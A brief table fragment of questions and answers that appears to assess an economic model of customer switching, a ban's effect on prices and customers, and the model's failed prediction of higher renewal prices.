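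| Are the decision rules really an equilibrium? | Not after the ban |
| Does the result hold in every equilibrium? | The loss to customers does, but the fall in switching does not |
| What if people choose less carefully? | The model has only perfect choosers and people who never switch |
| How does the influence work? | Through prices, so through incentives |
| Do people gain or lose, and by which preferences? | They lose, by preferences that the model keeps fixed |
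| What period does the figure cover? | One renewal, with no learning or growing habit |
| Did the model predict anything outside the data used to build it? | It predicted higher renewal prices, but they stayed flat |
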